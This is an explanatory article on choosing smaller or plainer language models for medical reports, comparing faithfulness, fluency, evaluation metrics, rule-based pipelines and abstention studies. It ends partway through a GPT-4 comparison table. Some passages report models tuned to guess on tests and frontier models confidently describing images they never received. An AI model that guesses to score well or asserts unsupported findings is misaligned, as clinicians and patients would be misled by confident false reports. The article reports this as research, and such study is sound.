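# Choosing smaller language models for safety-critical text such as medical reports, and the trade-off with fluency

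## Medical report writing by language model, and what faithfulness and fluency mean

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals now use language models to draft radiology reports, consultation notes and discharge summaries, usually for a clinician to check and sign. The drafts nearly always read well, but some contain a statement that nothing in the scan, the conversation or the chart supports. Other clinicians act on these documents, so one false sentence can change a patient's treatment.

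Some people argue for writing medical reports with smaller or plainer systems, which write less smoothly but, in their view, invent less. Others hold that the most capable models also keep closest to their source, so a hospital that chooses a weaker one loses accuracy for no benefit. A third group thinks size matters less than the evidence a model receives and the checks on its output. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the point about evidence. On radiology multiple-choice questions, which are a different task from writing a report, the quality of the evidence supplied affected safety more than scale alone did.

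### Four writing tasks

The tasks differ mainly in their input. For a radiology report, the input is an X-ray or scan. The report has two main parts: the findings, which describe what is visible, and the impression, a short conclusion that guides the next decision. A radiologist also has the reason for the examination, the scanning technique and the patient's earlier studies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* that most automated systems have received little of this information. In a narrower task, the model receives the finished findings as text and writes only the impression.

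An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from the transcript. Most of the small talk, half-answers and corrections that fill the transcript should not reach the note. A discharge summary has the longest input of all, because it condenses a chart containing days or weeks of notes, test results and drug orders for the next doctor and often for the patient too.

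Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) say in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that writing radiology impressions carries a notably different risk from summarizing physicians' notes. Checking the two also takes different skills, since a careful reader with enough time can compare a discharge summary with the chart, but only someone who can read the film can tell whether a radiology report agrees with it.

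### Why a likely sentence need not be a supported one

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the input and the text so far; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of its size. Training sets their values. Kang and colleagues, for instance, trained report writers of 3 to 7 billion parameters by minimizing

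$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference report, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the report's length. The penalty is large wherever the model gave the report's next token a low probability. A model can reduce the penalty by making better use of the image or by learning what reports usually contain.

A characteristic error that results is a reference to a prior exam the model never received. Radiologists often compare an image with earlier ones, and models trained on their reports learn to write such comparisons. For example, a report that Kang and colleagues reproduce from the reference data calls a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) "new from prior exam". *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of an older model's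 reports referred to previous studies it had never received. After the researchers deleted such sentences from the training reports and trained again, the false references fell by 99.8% and the model's score for naming the right diseases fell by 4.0%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language by any method, not only word-by-word prediction. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Models sort poorly when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong straight after that training.

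A model can avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to state something it lacks grounds for. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on tests are tuning them to guess. The birthday result applies only loosely to report writing, where the facts are supposed to be in the input. The reward for guessing is more worrying, because inputs have gaps that a model tuned to guess may fill with unsupported statements.

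A model may also describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images but deliberately left the images out. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing scans and photographs, 200 times for each kind, and its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image fails to upload and no error appears, a model could therefore still write a report.

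### The terms, and one finding written four ways

Faithfulness is how well a generated text agrees with its source, such as a transcript, chart or image. Factuality is how well the text agrees with real-world facts, regardless of the source. Fluency is how natural and readable the text is, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source does not support, and an omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out.

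Suppose a radiologist has noted three things on a chest X-ray:

> Small right pleural effusion, larger than on 3 March.
> No pneumothorax.
> 6 mm nodule in the left upper lobe.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a nodule is a small spot that is occasionally cancerous. A model has to turn the notes into prose.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clumsy and faithful | Right side has effusion of pleura, small, and is more large now than 3 March. Pneumothorax is not there. Nodule is there, 6 mm, lobe is left upper. |
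| Fluent and faithful | There is a small right pleural effusion, larger than on 3 March. There is no pneumothorax. A 6 mm nodule lies in the left upper lobe. |
| Fluent, with an invented finding | There is a small right pleural effusion, larger than on 3 March. Consolidation at the right base suggests pneumonia. There is no pneumothorax. A 6 mm nodule lies in the left upper lobe. |
| Fluent, with an omission | There is a small right pleural effusion, larger than on 3 March. There is no pneumothorax. |

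The clumsy version will irritate its reader but do little else. The invented pneumonia may lead to the patient being given unnecessary antibiotics. The last version is probably the hardest to catch, because everything it states is correct and a reader can't tell from the text that a nodule was left out.

Suppose the patient does have pneumonia and the radiologist missed it. The third version is then factual but still unfaithful, because the model had no grounds for the claim. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from a test that gave models deliberately altered facts. When told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is historically correct but unfaithful to the input. The same error with a patient's chart would replace an unusual but genuine value with a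 typical one.

Researchers classify hallucination in different ways. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which ignore the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with a news article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that they rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article. Adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one; the claim may be true, but readers cannot verify it from the article. For discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information as an omission only if it was necessary for safe and effective care.

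Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, which is "impactful" if it harms performance of the task and "benign" if it does not. They do not count obvious errors as hallucinations. Plausibility depends on the reader: a diagnosis wrongly inserted into a record summary will look right to any doctor who does not know the patient's history well. A benign error may become impactful if someone later relies on the record for a different decision.

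Their definition makes hallucinations hard to count, since the same sentence can be a hallucination for one reader and not for another. But it covers a risk that a plain count of unsupported statements misses. A system could make fewer serious errors than its predecessor and still leave patients worse off, if the remaining errors read so smoothly that the people checking miss them. Granstedt and colleagues illustrate this with a mock diagram and have no measurements, so it is a hypothesis about clinicians' attention. It is also the best reason to think that fluency could itself be a hazard.

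### Size is a separate property

These definitions apply to models of any size. A small model here means one that a hospital could run on its own machines, and it may have anywhere from under 300 million to about 30 billion parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date, and hospitals usually use it through a company's servers. How plainly a system writes is also separate from its size. A pipeline system decides what to say and then words it in a separate step, and its prose can be stiff whatever does the wording. Prompting (steering a model with instructions or examples in its input) can make a frontier model write in clipped notes, while a small model can learn to write like a radiologist through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task.

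Asadi and colleagues built a small model that was fluent but unfaithful. They fine-tuned a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. It relied only on patterns in the wording, yet on held-out questions it beat the frontier models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The frontier models, which were large and fluent, also described images they had not been given.

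Kochelka and colleagues had a separate language model score faithfulness and fluency independently, from 1 to 5, and withheld the source facts when it judged fluency. Gemma 4 31B and Tiny Aya scored almost the same on fluency (3.76 and 3.74), but Gemma scored 4.94 on faithfulness and Tiny Aya 3.66. The judge model has its own biases, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

### What each measure misses

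Fluency is the easiest property to rate and is now the least informative. Reiter (2026) observes in *NLG Evaluation* that model-written texts are almost always readable, so rating their readability reveals little. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), fluency scores varied more between judges than between systems. Polish is also a poor indicator of content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that model summaries were polished but less informative than human ones.

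The standard way to assess faithfulness is to have clinicians mark each error and say whether it matters. This is slow and expensive, and clinicians disagree. In one widely used set of chest X-ray reports, six radiologists counted errors by category. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, found that the average correlations between pairs of radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from about zero to 0.32 for insignificant ones. Outside medicine, *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that human faithfulness labels are unreliable for individual sentences.

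Raw error counts also favor reports that contain little, because a report with more findings has more chances for error, as *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) notes. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models*, which used models now several generations old on intensive-care records, GPT-4 produced four hallucinations, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none but left out more. Hallucinations and omissions therefore have to be counted together.

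Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE take little compute. They measure how many words or word sequences the generated text shares with a reference text. A simple version doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total length of both texts. Scored this way against the radiologist's three lines, the fluent and faithful version above gets 84%, the one with the invented pneumonia 73%, the one with the missing nodule 63%, and the clumsy but harmless one 55%. A clumsy text that copied the notes outright would have scored highest. *RadSight* (2026) points out that such scores count "no" like any other word, and that they penalize "heart enlargement" where the reference has "cardiomegaly", which means the same.

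Clinical-entity scores try to compare the medical content of two reports. The best known, RadGraph, uses a trained model to extract anatomical terms and observations, as *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization* (2022) explains. The model labels each observation definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and links the terms by relations such as "located at". The score is the overlap between the resulting graphs of the two reports. The extractor makes mistakes. In the original paper, *RadGraph* (2021), it scored 0.94 and 0.91 out of 1 for entities on two test sets but only 0.82 and 0.73 for relations, and it did worst on uncertain observations. *RadMatch* (2026) adds that entity scores ignore clinical significance, so omitting a nodule can lower the score as much as omitting a trivial finding.

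An LLM judge is a language model that scores the output of other models. GREEN, a judge built for radiology, lists clinically significant errors and explains them. Li and colleagues compared it with the older measures on 400 pairs of reports, each an original and a rewrite with either a serious error or a harmless change. A good measure would score low in the first column of figures and high in the second.

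| Measure | What it compares | Mean score, serious errors | Mean score, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short word sequences | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest word sequence in common | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| RadGraph | Entities and relations | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert | 14 disease labels | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | Errors listed by a language model | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Three of the five measures scored the dangerous reports well above the harmless ones. This is partly because Li and colleagues kept the surrounding text in the serious pairs but trimmed it in many harmless ones, so the serious pairs shared more words to begin with. The safest reading is that these measures track how much text has changed and hardly reflect how much the change matters.

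*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures with radiologists' error counts on 624 machine-written reports. Across all the reports, BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph showed no reliable relation to the number of significant errors, and CheXbert gave slightly higher scores to reports with more of them. GREEN did best, with a weak correlation of −0.18. Among reports on the same imaging study, BLEU also tracked errors weakly. A word-overlap score may therefore help to choose between drafts of one report, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is safe.

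General-purpose LLM judges are more flexible but can be badly wrong. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations in 1,000 summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5% of the same summaries. Human annotators agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of the disputed cases. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, of which 36 reported no test for bias and 13 involved no human expert. They warn that a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the text has the same gaps in knowledge and will pass the errors that both miss.

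*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* includes a comparison of human annotators and two LLM judges on a task of turning database facts into sentences. The annotators marked 14 outputs of T5-Large, an older fine-tuned model, as unfaithful, and each judge caught 11 of them. The annotators also marked 9 outputs of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent model working from a prompt, as unfaithful, but one judge caught only one of these and the other caught none. The numbers are very small and the task is not clinical, but if the pattern holds for medical text, automatic checking will make newer, prompted models look safer than they are.

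## The case for a smaller or plainer system

The argument for choosing a less fluent system predates chatbots and comes largely from researchers who built text generators out of hand-written rules. They hold that people who act on a text need accuracy more than polish, and that an error misleads more readers when the writing is fluent. They also think a system with one narrow job has fewer opportunities to make things up, and that its builders can test it on the worst cases as well as the average ones. A newer argument, about size itself, is that a small model may more easily identify questions it can't answer.

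### What readers want from a text they must act on

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, made this argument in two blog posts in the late 2010s. In *Generated Texts Must Be Accurate!*, he criticizes neural networks that summarized basketball games from match data. The summaries gave wrong numbers, put players on the wrong team and named a next opponent that the data did not contain. He was most surprised that the developers did not seem to regard this as a major problem. He argues that decision-makers can usually dig the facts out of an accurate but badly written text, although it is a hassle, whereas an inaccurate text may lead them to a bad decision. He wants summaries to stick strictly to the data, so if one says that the winners sang their victory song and the data do not mention a song, he counts an error even if they did sing.

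Reiter's main evidence, reported in *Does Deep Learning Prefer Readability over Accuracy?*, comes from SumTime, a rule-based program that wrote marine weather forecasts from numerical predictions. Forecast users compared pairs of forecasts and said which was more readable, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate overall. When they found one forecast more readable and the other more accurate, they judged the accurate one more appropriate in 55% of cases and the readable one in 18%. They preferred neither in the remaining 27%.

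That is good evidence about readers' priorities, but weaker evidence about how many errors they will tolerate. Reiter himself goes further than the result and thinks that in many settings even a small number of misleading texts is unacceptable. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2022) offer some support from practice, citing an industry panel's warning that rare accuracy errors can make users lose trust in a system and stop using it.

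Rules can produce good prose, though, at least in short texts about wind and waves. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005) found that forecast users preferred SumTime's texts to human ones, partly because it chose words better. The program avoided words that different people interpreted differently. In a later test, 14 experts rated SumTime's forecasts highest of several kinds for both clarity and accuracy. A simpler program that filled in templates came second for accuracy but next to last for clarity.

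There is less evidence for the claim that fluent errors do more harm. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that fluency and clarity can only increase the risk of an untrue text, because readers are more likely to take a well-written falsehood seriously. Reiter's post gives the example of a machine translation system that, working on text unlike its training data, produced "Take heed of your own souls", a fluent sentence unrelated to the input. Garbled output would have alerted the reader to the error. Van Deemter's claim and a similar hypothesis from Granstedt and colleagues are plausible, but neither comes with measurements.

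### Deciding what to say before how to say it

A pipeline system separates the content of a text from its wording. BabyTalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, built pipelines for newborn intensive care. One of its programs, which Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe in *BT-Nurse*, turned the electronic records of a twelve-hour shift into an English summary. It worked in six steps:

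1. Translate the records into a common set of concepts. The note "bolus of sodium chloride infusing" becomes a drug-administration event, with a drug and a method.
2. Fill gaps. If nobody entered the time of an intubation (the placing of a breathing tube), estimate it from the hourly ventilation records.
3. Clean up the sensor signals and extract events, such as a slow heartbeat, and longer trends.
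4. Apply medical rules, drawn up with a senior doctor and nurse, to judge how much each event matters and what caused it.
5. Select the events to report and arrange them.
6. Choose the words and grammar.

The program has chosen all the content by the end of step 5. Step 6 only puts the resulting list of events into words, so a developer can rewrite the phrasing rules to sound more natural without risking a new diagnosis. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the first five steps and readability mostly on the last. Reiter concedes that this separation is imperfect. Complicated content makes a text harder to read, and a badly chosen phrase can mislead even when the underlying fact is right, which Reiter also counts as an accuracy error. Step 2 also lets the program state an estimated time that nobody recorded.

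An end-to-end model chooses content and wording together. After it writes "There is a small right pleural effusion", the next token could be a full stop or the start of "with adjacent consolidation". The probability of each option reflects both what the image shows and how such sentences usually continue.

Training therefore has to set an exchange rate between accuracy and fluency, whether or not anyone chooses it. Imagine scoring each report by

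$$wA + (1-w)F$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $F$ is fluency, both from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on accuracy. A stiff report with $A = 1$ and $F = 0.6$ competes with a smooth one that has $A = 0.9$ and $F = 0.95$. The stiff report wins only if $w$ is above about 0.78. The numbers are invented, but they show that a developer could give accuracy three times the weight of fluency and still end up with the smooth, less accurate report. Real training rarely has such an explicit formula. Reiter suspected that the neural systems of 2018 leaned towards fluency because researchers evaluated them with measures like BLEU, which are very bad at detecting inaccuracy. He grants that making both choices together also allows good solutions that a pipeline rules out.

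One remedy at the time was to generate several drafts and discard the inaccurate ones, which worked to some degree for restaurant descriptions. Reiter doubted it would work for something as complex as BabyTalk, where he thought it might be easier to construct an accurate text from first principles than to check a neural network's draft. He was judging the tools of the time, so this is probably the most outdated part of his case.

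In the comments on his second post, a researcher who works on neural models objected that papers in the field already reported automatic fact checks alongside BLEU. Another commenter blamed the data, saying that developers had collected web texts containing facts missing from the paired input, so a model trained on them would learn to add facts. The chest X-ray result described earlier supports this explanation. Researchers nearly eliminated references to nonexistent prior exams, without a pipeline, by deleting sentences that mentioned prior exams from the training reports.

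### How BabyTalk's texts fared

BabyTalk's first prototype, BT-45, summarized about 45 minutes of a baby's data. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* describes an experiment away from the ward in which descriptions by human experts led to better decisions than the usual graphs, but BT-45's texts did not. This suggests that good written summaries are useful, but that BT-45's were not yet good enough.

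BT-Nurse then ran for two months on a ward in Edinburgh, where nurses judged its summaries about babies in their care. Hunter and colleagues could not compare these summaries directly with human ones, because the unit's nurses do not write detailed handover reports. Nurses agreed that the summary was understandable in 90% of 165 trials, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. Most other answers were neutral, but in 5.5% of trials nurses disagreed that the summary was accurate.

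Those figures are evidence that rules do not guarantee accuracy. Hunter and colleagues split the nurses' written comments into 237 separate points, of which 46 were about incorrect content. A few of these errors came from the patient records, but most came from bugs. For instance, BT-Nurse sometimes listed a problem as current after staff had dealt with it, because the program misread a database table. Such a false statement is as dangerous as a hallucination, but a programmer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and confirm that the error has gone. This is much harder to do with the parameters of a neural network.

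Missing content drew more than twice as many comments, 109 in all. Many concerned subjects that BT-Nurse was never meant to cover, since it reported on only two of ten physiological systems. This narrow coverage is partly why such a system invents less. Other comments showed a weakness of fixed rules. The program never mentioned the size of a breathing tube, because the size usually matters little, but one nurse wanted it stated for a very small baby with a size 2.0 tube. Omissions can also mislead people. In Van Deemter's example, if a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, listeners may infer that none is coming. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, lists omissions as a serious problem in fields from law to weather forecasting, with medicine a particular worry.

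Only 11 comments were about language. All were negative, and most were matters of personal taste. Eight other comments were about the story as a whole, such as a failure to connect an observation with the treatment that followed. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a narrative that makes such connections may be the main benefit of text over tables and graphs. If so, some of what readers experience as good writing is clinical content, which a plainer system can lose.

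### Testing for the worst case

Reiter also complains that researchers almost always report average performance. He argues that if every text has to meet a minimum standard, the tests need to include deliberately "nasty" and "weird" cases. In his 2026 survey, he expects this kind of safety evaluation to become more important.

Ruling out rare errors by sampling alone requires checking a large number of reports. If a system makes a serious error with probability $p$ on each report, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent reports is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that fewer than one report in 10,000 contains a serious error, a hospital would need experts to check about 30,000 reports and find no serious errors.

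Engineers can read the rules in a rule-based system, work out which inputs trigger each one and write tests for the boundaries. This doesn't find every bug, and nurses using BT-Nurse on live records still ran into some. Small language models don't share this advantage, because nobody can read even 300 million parameters as a list of instructions. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines gains a more modest advantage, since it can freeze the version it tested.

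### Copying more of the source

Training a language model to reuse more of the source's words can make it plainer without rebuilding it as a pipeline. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects faithfulness. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much of each reference summary came from the source, then trained a separate copy of BART on each group. Crowd workers judged the resulting summaries of 200 articles.

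On news headlines, the model trained on the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and its output was judged faithful 72% of the time. The model trained on the most copying took 87% of its words from the source, and its output was judged faithful 89% of the time. Faithfulness also rose with copying on how-to articles, but the size of the increase is less certain because the main results table appears to have the two columns for these articles swapped. If they are swapped, as the paper's other tables suggest, faithfulness rose from about 81% to 90%.

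Ladhak and colleagues used the four models as a baseline for judging other methods. Loss truncation, which drops training examples that the model predicts poorly, raised faithfulness on headlines from 83% to 87%. But it also increased copying, and the gain was slightly smaller than extra copying alone would have produced. A developer who reports fewer hallucinations may simply have made the model reword its source less.

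The trade-off can be reduced. Ladhak and colleagues also trained a checker to choose, from the four models' outputs, the most heavily reworded summary that it classified as faithful. On headlines, this cut the share of copied words from 76% to 65% while faithfulness stayed about the same, at 84% against 83%. When human judgments replaced the checker, faithfulness reached 98% with even less copying. At least one of the four summaries was usually a faithful rewording, and the main difficulty was identifying it.

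Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found a steeper fall when they compared models trained on two news collections, one with summaries close to the articles and one with heavily reworded summaries. The best model's faithfulness score dropped from 95% on the first to 61% on the second. Rewording probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since almost 77% of the human-written summaries in the second collection contain hallucinations themselves, which is why Ladhak and colleagues avoided it. Annotators also agreed less about the reworded summaries, with 70% siding with the majority on the best model's output, compared with 95% for the other collection. Durmus and colleagues take this as a sign that people find errors in reworded text harder to catch. Of the findings here, this comes closest to supporting van Deemter's claim, though the readers were crowd workers and the summaries differed in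 rewording rather than polish.

At the extreme, a system only copies whole sentences from its source. Each sentence is then nearly always faithful, but the text can still mislead. If a patient's lung collapsed on Wednesday, copying "No pneumothorax" from Monday's note into the discharge summary could be dangerous, even though the quotation is accurate. Copying is of little use for writing a note from a consultation transcript, which is mostly unsuitable for the note, or for reporting an X-ray, which contains no sentences to copy. Extra copying is most promising where the source is already good clinical prose, as when a model writes the impression from a radiologist's finished findings.

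### Whether a small model knows its limits

The arguments so far all favor plainer writing, and none depends on model size. Ladhak and colleagues used the same model throughout, and neither SumTime nor BabyTalk used a language model. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument for small models in OpenAI's summary of its 2025 work on hallucination, where they reject the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. If someone asks a question in Māori, a small model with no ability in the language can simply output "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. They add that estimating confidence correctly takes much less computation than answering correctly.

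The argument shows that a small model can abstain well, but not that small models do so in practice. The example also depends on the model knowing no Māori at all. A small model trained on some medical text is more like a model that knows some Māori, because it knows enough to produce a plausible answer but may not know enough to produce a correct one.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that training matters more. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, two of its smaller models behaved very differently:

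| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and almost as many right ones, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. To encourage models to abstain, Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if $p - c(1-p) > 0$, which means $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when more than 90% sure. Developers can apply this to a model of any size.

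In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice medical questions in 15 languages, designed to provoke hallucinations. They told each model not to answer if it was unsure, and recorded how often it abstained instead of answering wrongly. The first column of figures below covers Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. The second covers Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, for which models have much less training text.

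| Model | Type | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B | Small, general | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Small, general | 74.0 | 63.0 |
| Phi-4mini | Small, general | 90.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Larger, general | 72.0 | 65.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Larger, general | 92.7 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Larger, general | 90.7 | 84.0 |

The low-resource languages are close to a real version of the Māori example, but the result was the opposite. Every model abstained least in the languages it knew least about, and abstention fell most in a small model, Phi-4mini. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because QwQ and Qwen3 both have 32 billion parameters but their results differ by 20 points in both groups of languages.

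Three medical models did worst in the medium-resource languages, scoring 40 to 42. One of them, OpenBioLLM, has 8 billion parameters, and a hospital might choose such a model believing that a small specialist model would be careful. Ghosh and colleagues note that these models often answered despite being uncertain. A plausible explanation is that their medical training rewarded answering and never rewarded declining to answer.

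A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on the test, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from drafting a report from a chart. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the results don't support the idea that being small makes a model more likely to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

Some researchers defend specialization rather than smallness. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on language and health, claims to prove that general models are unsuited to medicine. Let $C$ be the cost of an error, $T$ the number of tasks a general model handles, and $P_g$ and $P_s$ the accuracy of the general and the specialized model. Wasi sets the risk of the general model at $T(1-P_g)C$ and that of a specialist with one task at $(1-P_s)C$. The ratio of the two is

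$$\frac{T(1-P_g)}{1-P_s}$$

This ratio doesn't depend on how serious errors are, because $C$ cancels out, although Wasi says that it grows without limit as errors become more serious. The factor $T$ is also misleading, because it comes from comparing one model doing many jobs with another doing only one. A hospital with $T$ tasks would need $T$ specialists, and their risks add up too. If the specialists are equally accurate, the ratio becomes $(1-P_g)/(1-P_s)$, which favors them only if they are more accurate at their own tasks than the general model. Wasi assumes that they usually are, and supports this with examples such as a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-3.5, now many generations old, on medical licensing questions. Wasi acknowledges that the case is mainly conceptual. Specialists have to be compared with current general models task by task, and the medical models in CLINIC did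 worse than the general ones on abstention.

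## The case for the most capable model

People who favor the most capable models think the hard part of a medical report is understanding the input. An AI scribe has to follow a conversation in which people interrupt, hedge and change their minds. A discharge summary depends on knowing which statements in a long chart are still true. On this view, the ability that makes a frontier model fluent also lets it keep track of negation, left and right, dates and retractions, because each depends on how one part of a text changes the meaning of another. A weaker model would lose track more often, so it would invent and omit more, and its plain style would not make up for those errors.

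### Understanding long, messy input

*One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes already in use, includes examples of misreading. In one test consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb splint but immediately changes to a wrist brace, and the note records the thumb splint as applied. In another, the transcript has only "yesterday", but the note gives a specific calendar date. A third patient recalls a long-term blood sugar result of about 7.7%, and the note records 7.0% without qualification. Training a model to copy more of its source would not have prevented the first error, because the clinician did mention the thumb splint. Better comprehension should prevent all three errors, though these examples don't show that a larger model would have avoided them.

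A less capable model might make more factual errors in a report. Training teaches a model what reports usually contain, and a model that can't follow the input has to rely more on that. It would then add typical details that don't apply to this patient and omit unusual ones that do.

Small differences in comprehension also add up over a long note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) reports an average of about 37 claims per AI-written note. If a model gets each claim right with probability $q$, and errors are independent, the whole note is right with probability $q^{37}$, which is 69% when $q$ is 0.99 but only 15% when $q$ is 0.95. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

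The same paper says that omissions appear to be more common than hallucinations in scribe notes, and that they burden the clinicians who review the notes. There is some evidence that weaker models omit more. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models had to list the drugs a patient was taking. The smaller models leveled off at about 7 to 10 drugs, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 remained nearly perfect on longer lists. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* found a similar pattern when 46 older models picked out diagnoses in 380 notes. GPT models, Claude models and some open models with 70 billion parameters or more did best, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters did worst.

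Some documents also require more than an accurate reading. According to *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a discharge summary combines a summary of the evidence with clinical inference and planning. This is another reasonable argument for frontier models. But an inference goes beyond what the record states, so a model that is good at clinical reasoning may also be good at adding plausible statements that nobody made.

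### GPT-4 against doctors and against its predecessor

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) gave early support to this view. Its models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It began with eight models, from 2.7 billion parameters up to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. The models wrote impressions from radiology findings, condensed patients' questions, listed medical problems from progress notes and drafted an assessment and plan from a consultation. GPT-4 had the best scores of the eight on automatic measures when its prompt contained as many worked examples as would fit.

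Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with ones by medical experts, without knowing which was which. They rated the two equivalent in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and preferred the experts' in the remaining 19%. GPT-4's summaries were more complete, although they were about the same length. The researchers also counted three kinds of false information:

| Error | GPT-4 samples | Expert samples |
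|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changed a fact in the source | 2% | 4% |
| Invented information (hallucination) | 5% | 12% |

The physician reading one summary assumed the model had made up a urinary tract infection, but the human expert had made it up. Experts also sometimes confused left and right in radiology impressions where GPT-4 did not.

The comparison with experts is little help in choosing a model, because the physicians read summaries from only one model. Nobody counted hallucinations in the smaller models' output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored far higher than the other models on the automatic measures once they had enough examples, but size did not predict how the other models ranked. FLAN-T5, with 2.7 billion parameters, beat the newer FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion.

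The physicians also did not test GPT-4 on especially long or messy input. The radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens, depending on the dataset, and the progress notes about 1,000. Van Veen and colleagues left consultations, the longest inputs, out of this part of the study because reading so many transcripts would have been unwieldy. The experts' hallucination rate may also be inflated, because they wrote their radiology impressions during routine care, when they could see the images. Anything they mentioned that was visible in the images but missing from the written findings would have counted as invented.

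*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. For each of 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, both models wrote a discharge summary from the clinician's note, which was typically about 800 words long. Emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note.

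| Result | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with no errors | 33% | 10% |
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Summaries with an omission | 47% | 50% |
| Median length | 235 words | 370 words |

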